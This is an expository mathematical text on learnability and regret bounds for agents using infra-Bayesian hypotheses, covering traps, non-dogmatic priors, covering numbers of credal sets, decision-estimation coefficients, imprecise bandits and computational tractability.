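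A class of just two environments can be unlearnable. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses an example from Marcus Hutter. In the first environment, an agent that goes left at step 0 enters heaven, where its loss is 0 forever, and an agent that goes right enters hell, where its loss is 1 forever. The second environment swaps left and right. For every γ, each deterministic policy has regret 1 in one of the two environments, and tossing a fair coin gives regret 1/2 in both. Hell is a trap, a state that keeps the regret away from 0 however much time remains.

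*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives examples of learnable classes of ordinary environments. One consists of bandits, in which the distribution of each observation depends only on the current action. Another consists of environments with finitely many hidden states, where from any state the agent has a policy that eventually reaches any other state with certainty. In these environments, a mistake over a short period does no lasting harm.

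It also states that a countable class of environments is learnable if all its finite subsets are. The same holds for laws. For each n, some policies learn the first n laws, so there is a γₙ beyond which their regret on each of these laws is at most 1/n. We can choose the γₙ to increase to 1. The agent then uses the policies for the first n laws while γ lies between γₙ and γₙ₊₁. Each law is eventually among the first n, so the regret on it tends to 0.

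### Policies that are optimal for a prior

Learnability requires only that suitable policies exist. An agent doesn't need to search for them if it has a non-dogmatic prior, meaning one that gives every law in the class positive weight.

**Learning theorem.** Suppose a countable class of crisp causal laws is learnable and ζ is a non-dogmatic prior over it. For each γ, let π*_γ be an optimal policy for ζ and the loss L_γ. Then the policies π*_γ learn the class.

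For the proof, let R(π, γ) be the average regret ζ₁Reg(π, Λ₁, L_γ) + ζ₂Reg(π, Λ₂, L_γ) + …. It differs from the average worst-case loss only by the average of the minimum losses, which does not depend on π, so the policy π*_γ also minimises R(π, γ).

Let π_γ be policies that learn the class, and take any ε > 0. Finitely many laws have all but ε/2 of the prior weight. For γ close enough to 1, the regret of π_γ on each of these laws is below ε/2. The remaining laws contribute at most ε/2 to the average, since no regret exceeds 1. Hence R(π_γ, γ) < ε, and so R(π_γ, γ) tends to 0. All terms in the average are non-negative, so for every law Λⱼ

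ζⱼ · lim sup Reg(π*_γ, Λⱼ, L_γ) ≤ lim sup R(π*_γ, γ) ≤ lim sup R(π_γ, γ) = 0.

Since ζⱼ is positive, the regret of π*_γ on Λⱼ tends to 0.

Appel's proof in *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)* also relies on finitely many hypotheses having nearly all the weight, and it covers general belief functions. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* treats the case where each hypothesis is a single environment. It argues by contradiction and exchanges the limit γ → 1 with the sum over hypotheses. This assumes that each regret has a limit, which may not hold when policies are chosen separately for each γ. For example, with equal weights on the two environments with heaven and hell, going left and going right are both optimal for every γ, and policies that alternate between them as γ approaches 1 have regrets that alternate between 0 and 1. The argument with lim sup avoids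 this problem.

The theorem requires positive weights because an agent can ignore a law of weight 0. In the two-urn example, if all the weight is on law A, the agent always draws from the left urn and has a regret of 0.4 on law B. Small weights also weaken the guarantee, since the regret on Λⱼ can be as large as the average regret divided by its weight ζⱼ. With a weight of 0.001, an average regret of 0.0001 guarantees only that the regret on that law is at most 0.1.

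The theorem also gives guarantees in environments that are not on the agent's list. If the true environment is one of those that generate Λⱼ, the agent's expected loss is at most Vⱼ(π*_γ), which tends to the lowest loss the agent can guarantee under Λⱼ. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows how learning can fail without such a law. In its example, a bad action always gives loss 1 and a good action always gives loss 0. The policy takes the bad action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and takes the good action forever after the first deviation. In any bandit environment, it takes the bad action fewer than three times on average, so it learns the class of all bandits. But in an environment that alternates forever, it always takes the bad action.

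We can enlarge the class by adding the law generated by all environments, which expresses complete ignorance about the observations. Always taking the good action still has a worst-case loss of 0, but the policy above has a worst-case loss of 1, so it does not learn the enlarged class. A policy that learns the enlarged class must have a loss that tends to 0 in every environment. This guarantee is strong because the losses do not depend on the observations. If they did, complete ignorance might leave every policy with a high worst-case loss, in which case the added law would guarantee very little.

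### Compactness for each γ and the limit γ → 1

The inequalities in the learning theorem use only that the prior is a countable sum with positive weights. Topology guarantees that the minimum in the definition of regret and the policies π*_γ exist, but this is not essential. We could replace the minimum with an infimum and let π*_γ be any policy whose average loss is within 1 − γ of the infimum. The upper bound on its average regret would then be R(π_γ, γ) + (1 − γ), which also tends to 0.

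Conversely, the topology does not guarantee learnability. In the example with heaven and hell, the class is not learnable even though the spaces of policies and destinies are compact, both environments define continuous laws, and each prior has an optimal policy for every γ.

Compactness guarantees that for each γ and ε, some finite list of policies approximates all others to within ε, but the list grows as γ approaches 1. For ε = 0.01, it must cover every way of acting in the first 44 steps if γ = 0.9, in the first 459 steps if γ = 0.99, and in the first 4,603 steps if γ = 0.999. The distance between two policies that first differ at step t is γᵗ, which tends to 1 as γ does. In the limit, any two different policies would be at distance 1, and an infinite space with this metric is not compact.

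As γ approaches 1, optimal policies can even converge to a policy that performs as badly as possible. Suppose an agent receives nothing until it stops. If it stops at step n ≥ 1, it receives 1 − 1/n at that step and every later one, so its discounted payoff is γⁿ(1 − 1/n). For γ = 0.99, stopping at step 10 or 11 is optimal and gives about 0.81. For γ = 0.9999, stopping at step 100 or 101 is optimal and gives about 0.98. As γ approaches 1, the optimal payoff tends to 1, but the optimal policies converge to "never stop", which has a payoff of 0 for every γ.

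## What regret bounds require beyond compactness

The crisp infradistributions over a compact space form a compact space, so for every ε > 0 there is a finite list of them such that every crisp infradistribution is within ε of one on the list. How fast an agent can learn depends partly on how long this list must be. The previous section's learning theorem gives a poor rate, because it bounds the regret on each law only by n times the average regret when n laws have equal prior weight. Better algorithms replace n with its logarithm, so we need to know how fast the logarithm of the list's minimum length grows as ε shrinks.

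### Counting credal sets

The ε-covering number of a collection is the smallest number of members such that every member lies within ε of one of them. For two outcomes, every closed interval inside [0, 1] is within 0.005 of one of the 5,151 intervals with both endpoints among 0, 0.01, …, 1. In general, about 1/(8ε²) intervals are enough. The logarithm of this number grows only like 2 ln(1/ε), so halving ε adds about 1.4 to the logarithm.

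For three outcomes, a credal set is a convex region inside a triangle, and its boundary can curve in many ways.

By **Bronshtein's theorem**, the space of compact convex subsets of a fixed bounded region in d-dimensional space (d ≥ 2), under the Hausdorff distance, has an ε-covering number whose logarithm is of order ε^(−(d−1)/2).

Bronshtein proved the upper and lower bounds in 1976, according to *Entropy of convex functions on R^d* (2015). The distributions on k outcomes form a (k − 1)-dimensional region, so the exponent for credal sets is (k − 2)/2. The logarithm is of order 1/√ε for three outcomes, 1/ε for four and 1/ε⁴ for ten.

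A family of clipped disks explains the exponent. Take the largest disk inside the triangle of distributions on three outcomes, which has radius 0.41. A straight cut removes a cap from the disk, and a cap of height ε has a width of order √ε. For ε = 0.01, the edge of the disk has room for 14 separate caps. We can remove or keep each cap independently, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 convex regions, any two of them 0.01 apart. For ε = 0.0001 there is room for 141 caps, and the number of regions exceeds 10⁴². (These are Euclidean distances. The KR distance is between 0.7 and 0.82 times as large if the outcomes are at distance 1 from one another.)

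Infradistributions that are not crisp need longer lists. The measures over k outcomes with mass at most 1 form a region of dimension k, and a cohomogeneous infradistribution corresponds to a convex set in that region. The exponent is (k − 1)/2, so the logarithm of the list's length grows like 1/√ε even for two outcomes. More generally, an infradistribution set H is the region on and above the graph of a convex function, which assigns to each measure its lowest b term. *Covering Numbers for Convex Functions* (2012) bounds the covering numbers of convex functions by applying Bronshtein's theorem to such regions. If the masses and b terms of all minimal points have a common bound, the exponent is at most k/2.

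On an infinite outcome space such as [0, 1], the logarithm of the covering number grows faster than any power of 1/ε. For every k, [0, 1] contains k distinct points, and the credal sets over those points alone make the logarithm grow at least as fast as (1/ε)^((k − 2)/2). The space of credal sets over [0, 1] is still compact, so compactness alone doesn't imply any particular rate.

### Why a nearby hypothesis must be enlarged

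A credal set on an agent's list can be close to the true one without containing it. Suppose the true hypothesis allows any probability of red in [0.192, 0.508], and the nearest interval on the list is [0.195, 0.505]. If the environment uses the probability 0.192 on every draw, it violates the listed hypothesis, which then guarantees nothing. After about 70,000 draws, the frequency of red will typically be two standard deviations below 0.195. An agent that discards refuted hypotheses will eventually discard this one, even though it is the closest on the list to the truth.

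The remedy is to enlarge every listed set to include all distributions within ε of it. With ε = 0.005, the listed interval becomes [0.19, 0.51], which contains the true one. In general, if a listed set is within Hausdorff distance ε of the true set, the enlarged set contains the true set and is within 2ε of it.

For payoffs between 0 and 1 on two outcomes, the worst-case value of the enlarged set can be up to 2ε lower than that of the true set. An agent that accepts this lower value may lose up to 2εT over T rounds, which is 2√T when ε = 1/√T. For a million rounds, ε is 0.001, the loss is at most 2,000, and the list has about 125,000 intervals, a number whose natural logarithm is only 11.7.

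### Regret bounds for credal sets over finitely many outcomes

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a general theory of such rates. In each of T rounds, an agent chooses an action, observes an outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on both. A model assigns to each action a closed convex set of distributions over outcomes. Nature may choose any distribution in this set, and its choice may depend on the past. Regret is defined as in the previous section, but with the total reward over T rounds instead of the discounted loss. An action can also be a policy for a whole episode, in which case the outcome is everything that happens in the episode.

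The theory uses crisp hypotheses and the Hellinger distance in place of KR. For distributions μ and ν on finitely many outcomes, its square is

D²(μ, ν) = 1 − the sum of √(μ(o)ν(o)) over all outcomes o.

The Hellinger distance reflects how many observations it takes to tell two distributions apart. Coins with probabilities of heads 0.5 and 0.51 are as far apart in KR distance as coins with probabilities 0 and 0.01. But the squared Hellinger distance is 0.00005 for the first pair and 0.005 for the second, because a single head rules out the coin that never lands heads.

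Appel and Kosoy compare an estimate E with a model M using the one-sided Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from a point of E(a) to the set M(a). If the estimate for an urn is "exactly 0.3", its distance to the model [0.2, 0.5] is zero. Observations that fit the estimate also fit the model, so they cannot refute the model.

An agent should choose actions that either earn nearly as much as the true model guarantees or reveal that the current estimate is wrong. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how well an agent can do this. If the class of models is compact, it has the form

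dec(ε) = the minimum over γ ≥ 0 of max(c(γ), 0) + γε²,

where, for an estimate E,

c(γ) = min over p of max over M of [ v*(M) − v(E, p) − γD²(E, M, p) ],

and dec(ε) takes the worst case over E. Here p is a probability distribution over actions, v*(M) is the best worst-case reward under M, v(E, p) is the average reward predicted by E, and D²(E, M, p) is the average squared distance from E to M. Compactness matters here because the proof of the formula exchanges a minimum and a maximum.

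**Upper bound.** Suppose an estimator meets two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ: its squared distances to every true model sum to at most β over T rounds, and its predicted rewards exceed the true expected rewards by at most α in total. Then some algorithm has regret at most 2T · dec(√(β/T)) + α + 2Tδ.

The bound on α is a separate requirement. Suppose a true model guarantees that an action gives a reward of at least 0.7. If the environment gives 0.8 and the estimator predicts 0.9, the estimate is at distance zero from the model but too optimistic.

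For finitely many models and outcomes, Appel and Kosoy construct an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor, and the market odds keep the bettors' total wealth constant. The bettor for a true model tends to gain whenever the odds lie outside its model's set. That bettor's wealth can't exceed the total, so the odds can't stay far from the true model for long. Another bettor profits when the predicted rewards are too high. For n models, this gives β = ln(2n/δ) and α of order √T. With the 5,151 intervals and δ = 0.01, β is about 13.8, however many rounds there are.

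For an infinite class, the estimator uses the enlarged members of a finite cover. At least one of them contains the truth and is within 2ε of it in Hellinger distance. The squared distance from the estimate to the truth is at most twice the squared distance to this enlarged model plus twice (2ε)², so

β = 2 ln(2N(ε)/δ) + 8Tε²,

where N(ε) is the covering number in the Hausdorff distance based on Hellinger. With ε = 1/√T, the enlargement adds only 8 to β.

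We can combine this with Bronshtein's theorem for the class of all credal sets, assuming finitely many actions. When the outcomes are distance 1 apart, the squared Hellinger distance is at most the KR distance, so a cover to within ε² in KR is also a cover to within ε in Hellinger. For K actions, dec(ε) is at most 2ε√K, which we can show by choosing each action with probability roughly inverse to its estimated shortfall. Balancing the two terms of β then gives the following rates, up to constants and logarithms.

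| Outcomes | Logarithm of the KR covering number | Regret bound from covering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 ln(1/ε) | T^(1/2) |
| 3 | ε^(−1/2) | T^(2/3) |
| 4 | ε^(−1) | T^(3/4) |
| 10 | ε^(−4) | T^(9/10) |

Covering achieves these rates, but they are not lower bounds on regret. When there are finitely many actions, Exp3, a standard adversarial bandit algorithm, has regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of credal sets. This is possible because an agent can learn which actions give high rewards without learning the credal sets.

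The argument also requires finitely many outcomes. On a finite space, KR and Hellinger give the same convergent sequences, so the Hausdorff distance based on Hellinger gives the same topology on crisp infradistributions as infra-KR. On an infinite space, all point masses are equally far apart in Hellinger distance, as they are in total variation, so no finite list of credal sets comes within a small ε of every credal set.

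### Keeping only the relevant part of a hypothesis

Appel and Kosoy also treat robust Markov decision processes, in which each state-action pair determines a credal set for the next state and reward. With S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, they obtain regret of order √(H²S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, assuming the expected total reward is bounded. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3).

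This class contains every credal set for the next state, so the size of a direct cover would involve Bronshtein's exponent. The proof replaces each process by a less informative one. For every step and state, the replacement constrains only one recommended action, requiring only that the expected value of r + f(s) be at least c, where r is the reward and f assigns a value to each next state s. Specifying this constraint takes only S + 1 numbers instead of a whole convex set. The replacement is true whenever the original is, and low regret on the replacement implies low regret on the original.

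The general lower bound on regret is weaker than the upper bound. If dec(ε) shrinks like ε, ε^(1/2) or ε^(1/3), the upper bounds, ignoring estimation errors, are of order T^(1/2), T^(3/4) and T^(5/6). The lower bound does not apply in the first case and gives T^(1/2) and T^(3/4) in the other two, up to logarithms. The two bounds are still close enough to determine when regret of order T^c is possible for some c < 1. It is impossible if dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, and possible if dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and α and β are bounded by powers of T with exponents below 1.

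### Low-dimensional classes with high regret

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies compact sets of actions and hypotheses with finitely many parameters. The outcomes lie in a compact convex subset of a finite-dimensional space. Each hypothesis requires only that the expected outcome lie in an affine subspace, such as a line or plane, that depends on the action. The credal sets are crisp and closed in the weak topology, and the theory uses finite-dimensional geometry instead of the infra-KR distance.

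Over N rounds, the regret is of order √N up to logarithms. The coefficient is R · D² · W^(5/6) / S, where D is the number of parameters and W is the number of linear constraints. Appel and Kosoy later reduced the D² to D for finitely many actions and outcomes. If different hypotheses are separated by a suitable positive gap, the regret grows only like ln N.

R resembles the condition number of a matrix. S measures the angle at which the affine subspaces meet the boundary of the outcome set. When a subspace is nearly tangent to the boundary, a tiny error in the constraint can cause a much larger error in the credal set. For example, if a line passes through a disk of radius 1 at distance 0.9999 from the centre, the part inside the disk extends 0.014 to each side of its midpoint. Moving the line outward by 0.0001 shrinks that part to a single point. Compactness keeps R finite but does not keep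 S away from 0.

Kosoy also proves that some condition of this kind is necessary. In the limiting case of the example, the outcomes are the points y of the unit ball in D dimensions, the actions are unit vectors x, and the reward is x · y. The hypothesis is that the expected outcome satisfies u · y ≤ 1/2 for an unknown unit vector u. The best action is −u, which guarantees an expected reward of at least −1/2.

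Suppose nature answers each action x with the outcome −(1/2 + δ)x, so that the agent falls δ short of that guarantee. This answer is consistent with the hypothesis unless −x is within an angle of about 2√δ of u. Each round therefore excludes only a small patch of directions for u, and covering the sphere takes on the order of δ^(−(D−1)/2) patches. If δ is of order N^(−2/(D−1)), nature can continue for N rounds, and the total regret is of order N^((D−3)/(D−1)). For D = 11 this is N^0.8.

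The hypothesis class is compact, and the logarithm of its covering number grows only like (D − 1) ln(1/ε). The high regret therefore comes from how little the learner finds out from each action. The actual theorem uses affine constraints whose value of S approaches 0, and the regret has the same order when S is about 1/N. In another example, the hypotheses have only one free parameter, but R is of order N^(3/2) and the regret grows linearly in N.

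### Sets of labels instead of sets of distributions

Even a finite class can be harder to learn than one would expect from the logarithm of its size. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) considers hypotheses that assign each instance x a set h(x) of allowed labels from a finite list, without probabilities. They resemble sharp infradistributions, which take the worst case over a set of outcomes. In each round the learner sees an instance, predicts a set of labels and then sees one label. The prediction is correct if it contains that label and no label outside h(x).

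Let the instances be 1, …, 100 and the labels 0 and 1. Hypothesis k allows only label 1 on instance k and both labels on every other instance. If the learner predicts {0, 1} on instance k and hypothesis k is true, the prediction is wrong, but the label 1 that follows does not reveal the error. If the learner predicts {1} and the label is 0, the prediction is wrong and the label rules out only hypothesis k. Every deterministic learner can therefore make 99 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. If each of the 100 hypotheses allowed only one label per instance, a learner could guarantee at most 6 mistakes.

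Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes in N rounds is either bounded by a constant, of order √N, or equal to N. Two combinatorial dimensions, which count how often nature can force a mistake, determine which case applies. For n hypotheses, the number of mistakes is at most of order √(N log n), with a coefficient that depends on the label sets.

The theory uses no metric on hypotheses, including infra-KR, and compactness does not determine the rate here either. For example, the class of all assignments of subsets of {0, 1} to the whole numbers is compact under pointwise convergence, by Tychonoff's theorem, but nature can force a mistake in every round.

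### Computation

A finite list of hypotheses can also be too long to use. The number of members a cover needs typically grows exponentially in the number of parameters D, and the algorithms of Appel and Kosoy are not computationally efficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case of the 2024 setting. Actions and outcomes lie in Euclidean balls, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis imposes linear equations on the action and the expected outcome. Again, the hypotheses are finite-dimensional and crisp, and S must have a positive lower bound.

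The algorithm maintains an ellipsoid rather than a cover. The ellipsoid represents the combinations of action and expected outcome that the algorithm treats as possible. It starts small, so it initially excludes some bad outcomes, and the algorithm overestimates what actions guarantee. The algorithm repeats the most promising action until the average outcome is far enough from the ellipsoid's predictions, and then enlarges the ellipsoid. Each enlargement at least doubles a certain determinant, so only about log T enlargements occur in T rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order √T, which is the best any algorithm can achieve. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T.

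Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P = NP. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of probability distributions on finitely many outcomes. Finding the best action is then hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis. In another example, finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy, but learning is still computationally hard.
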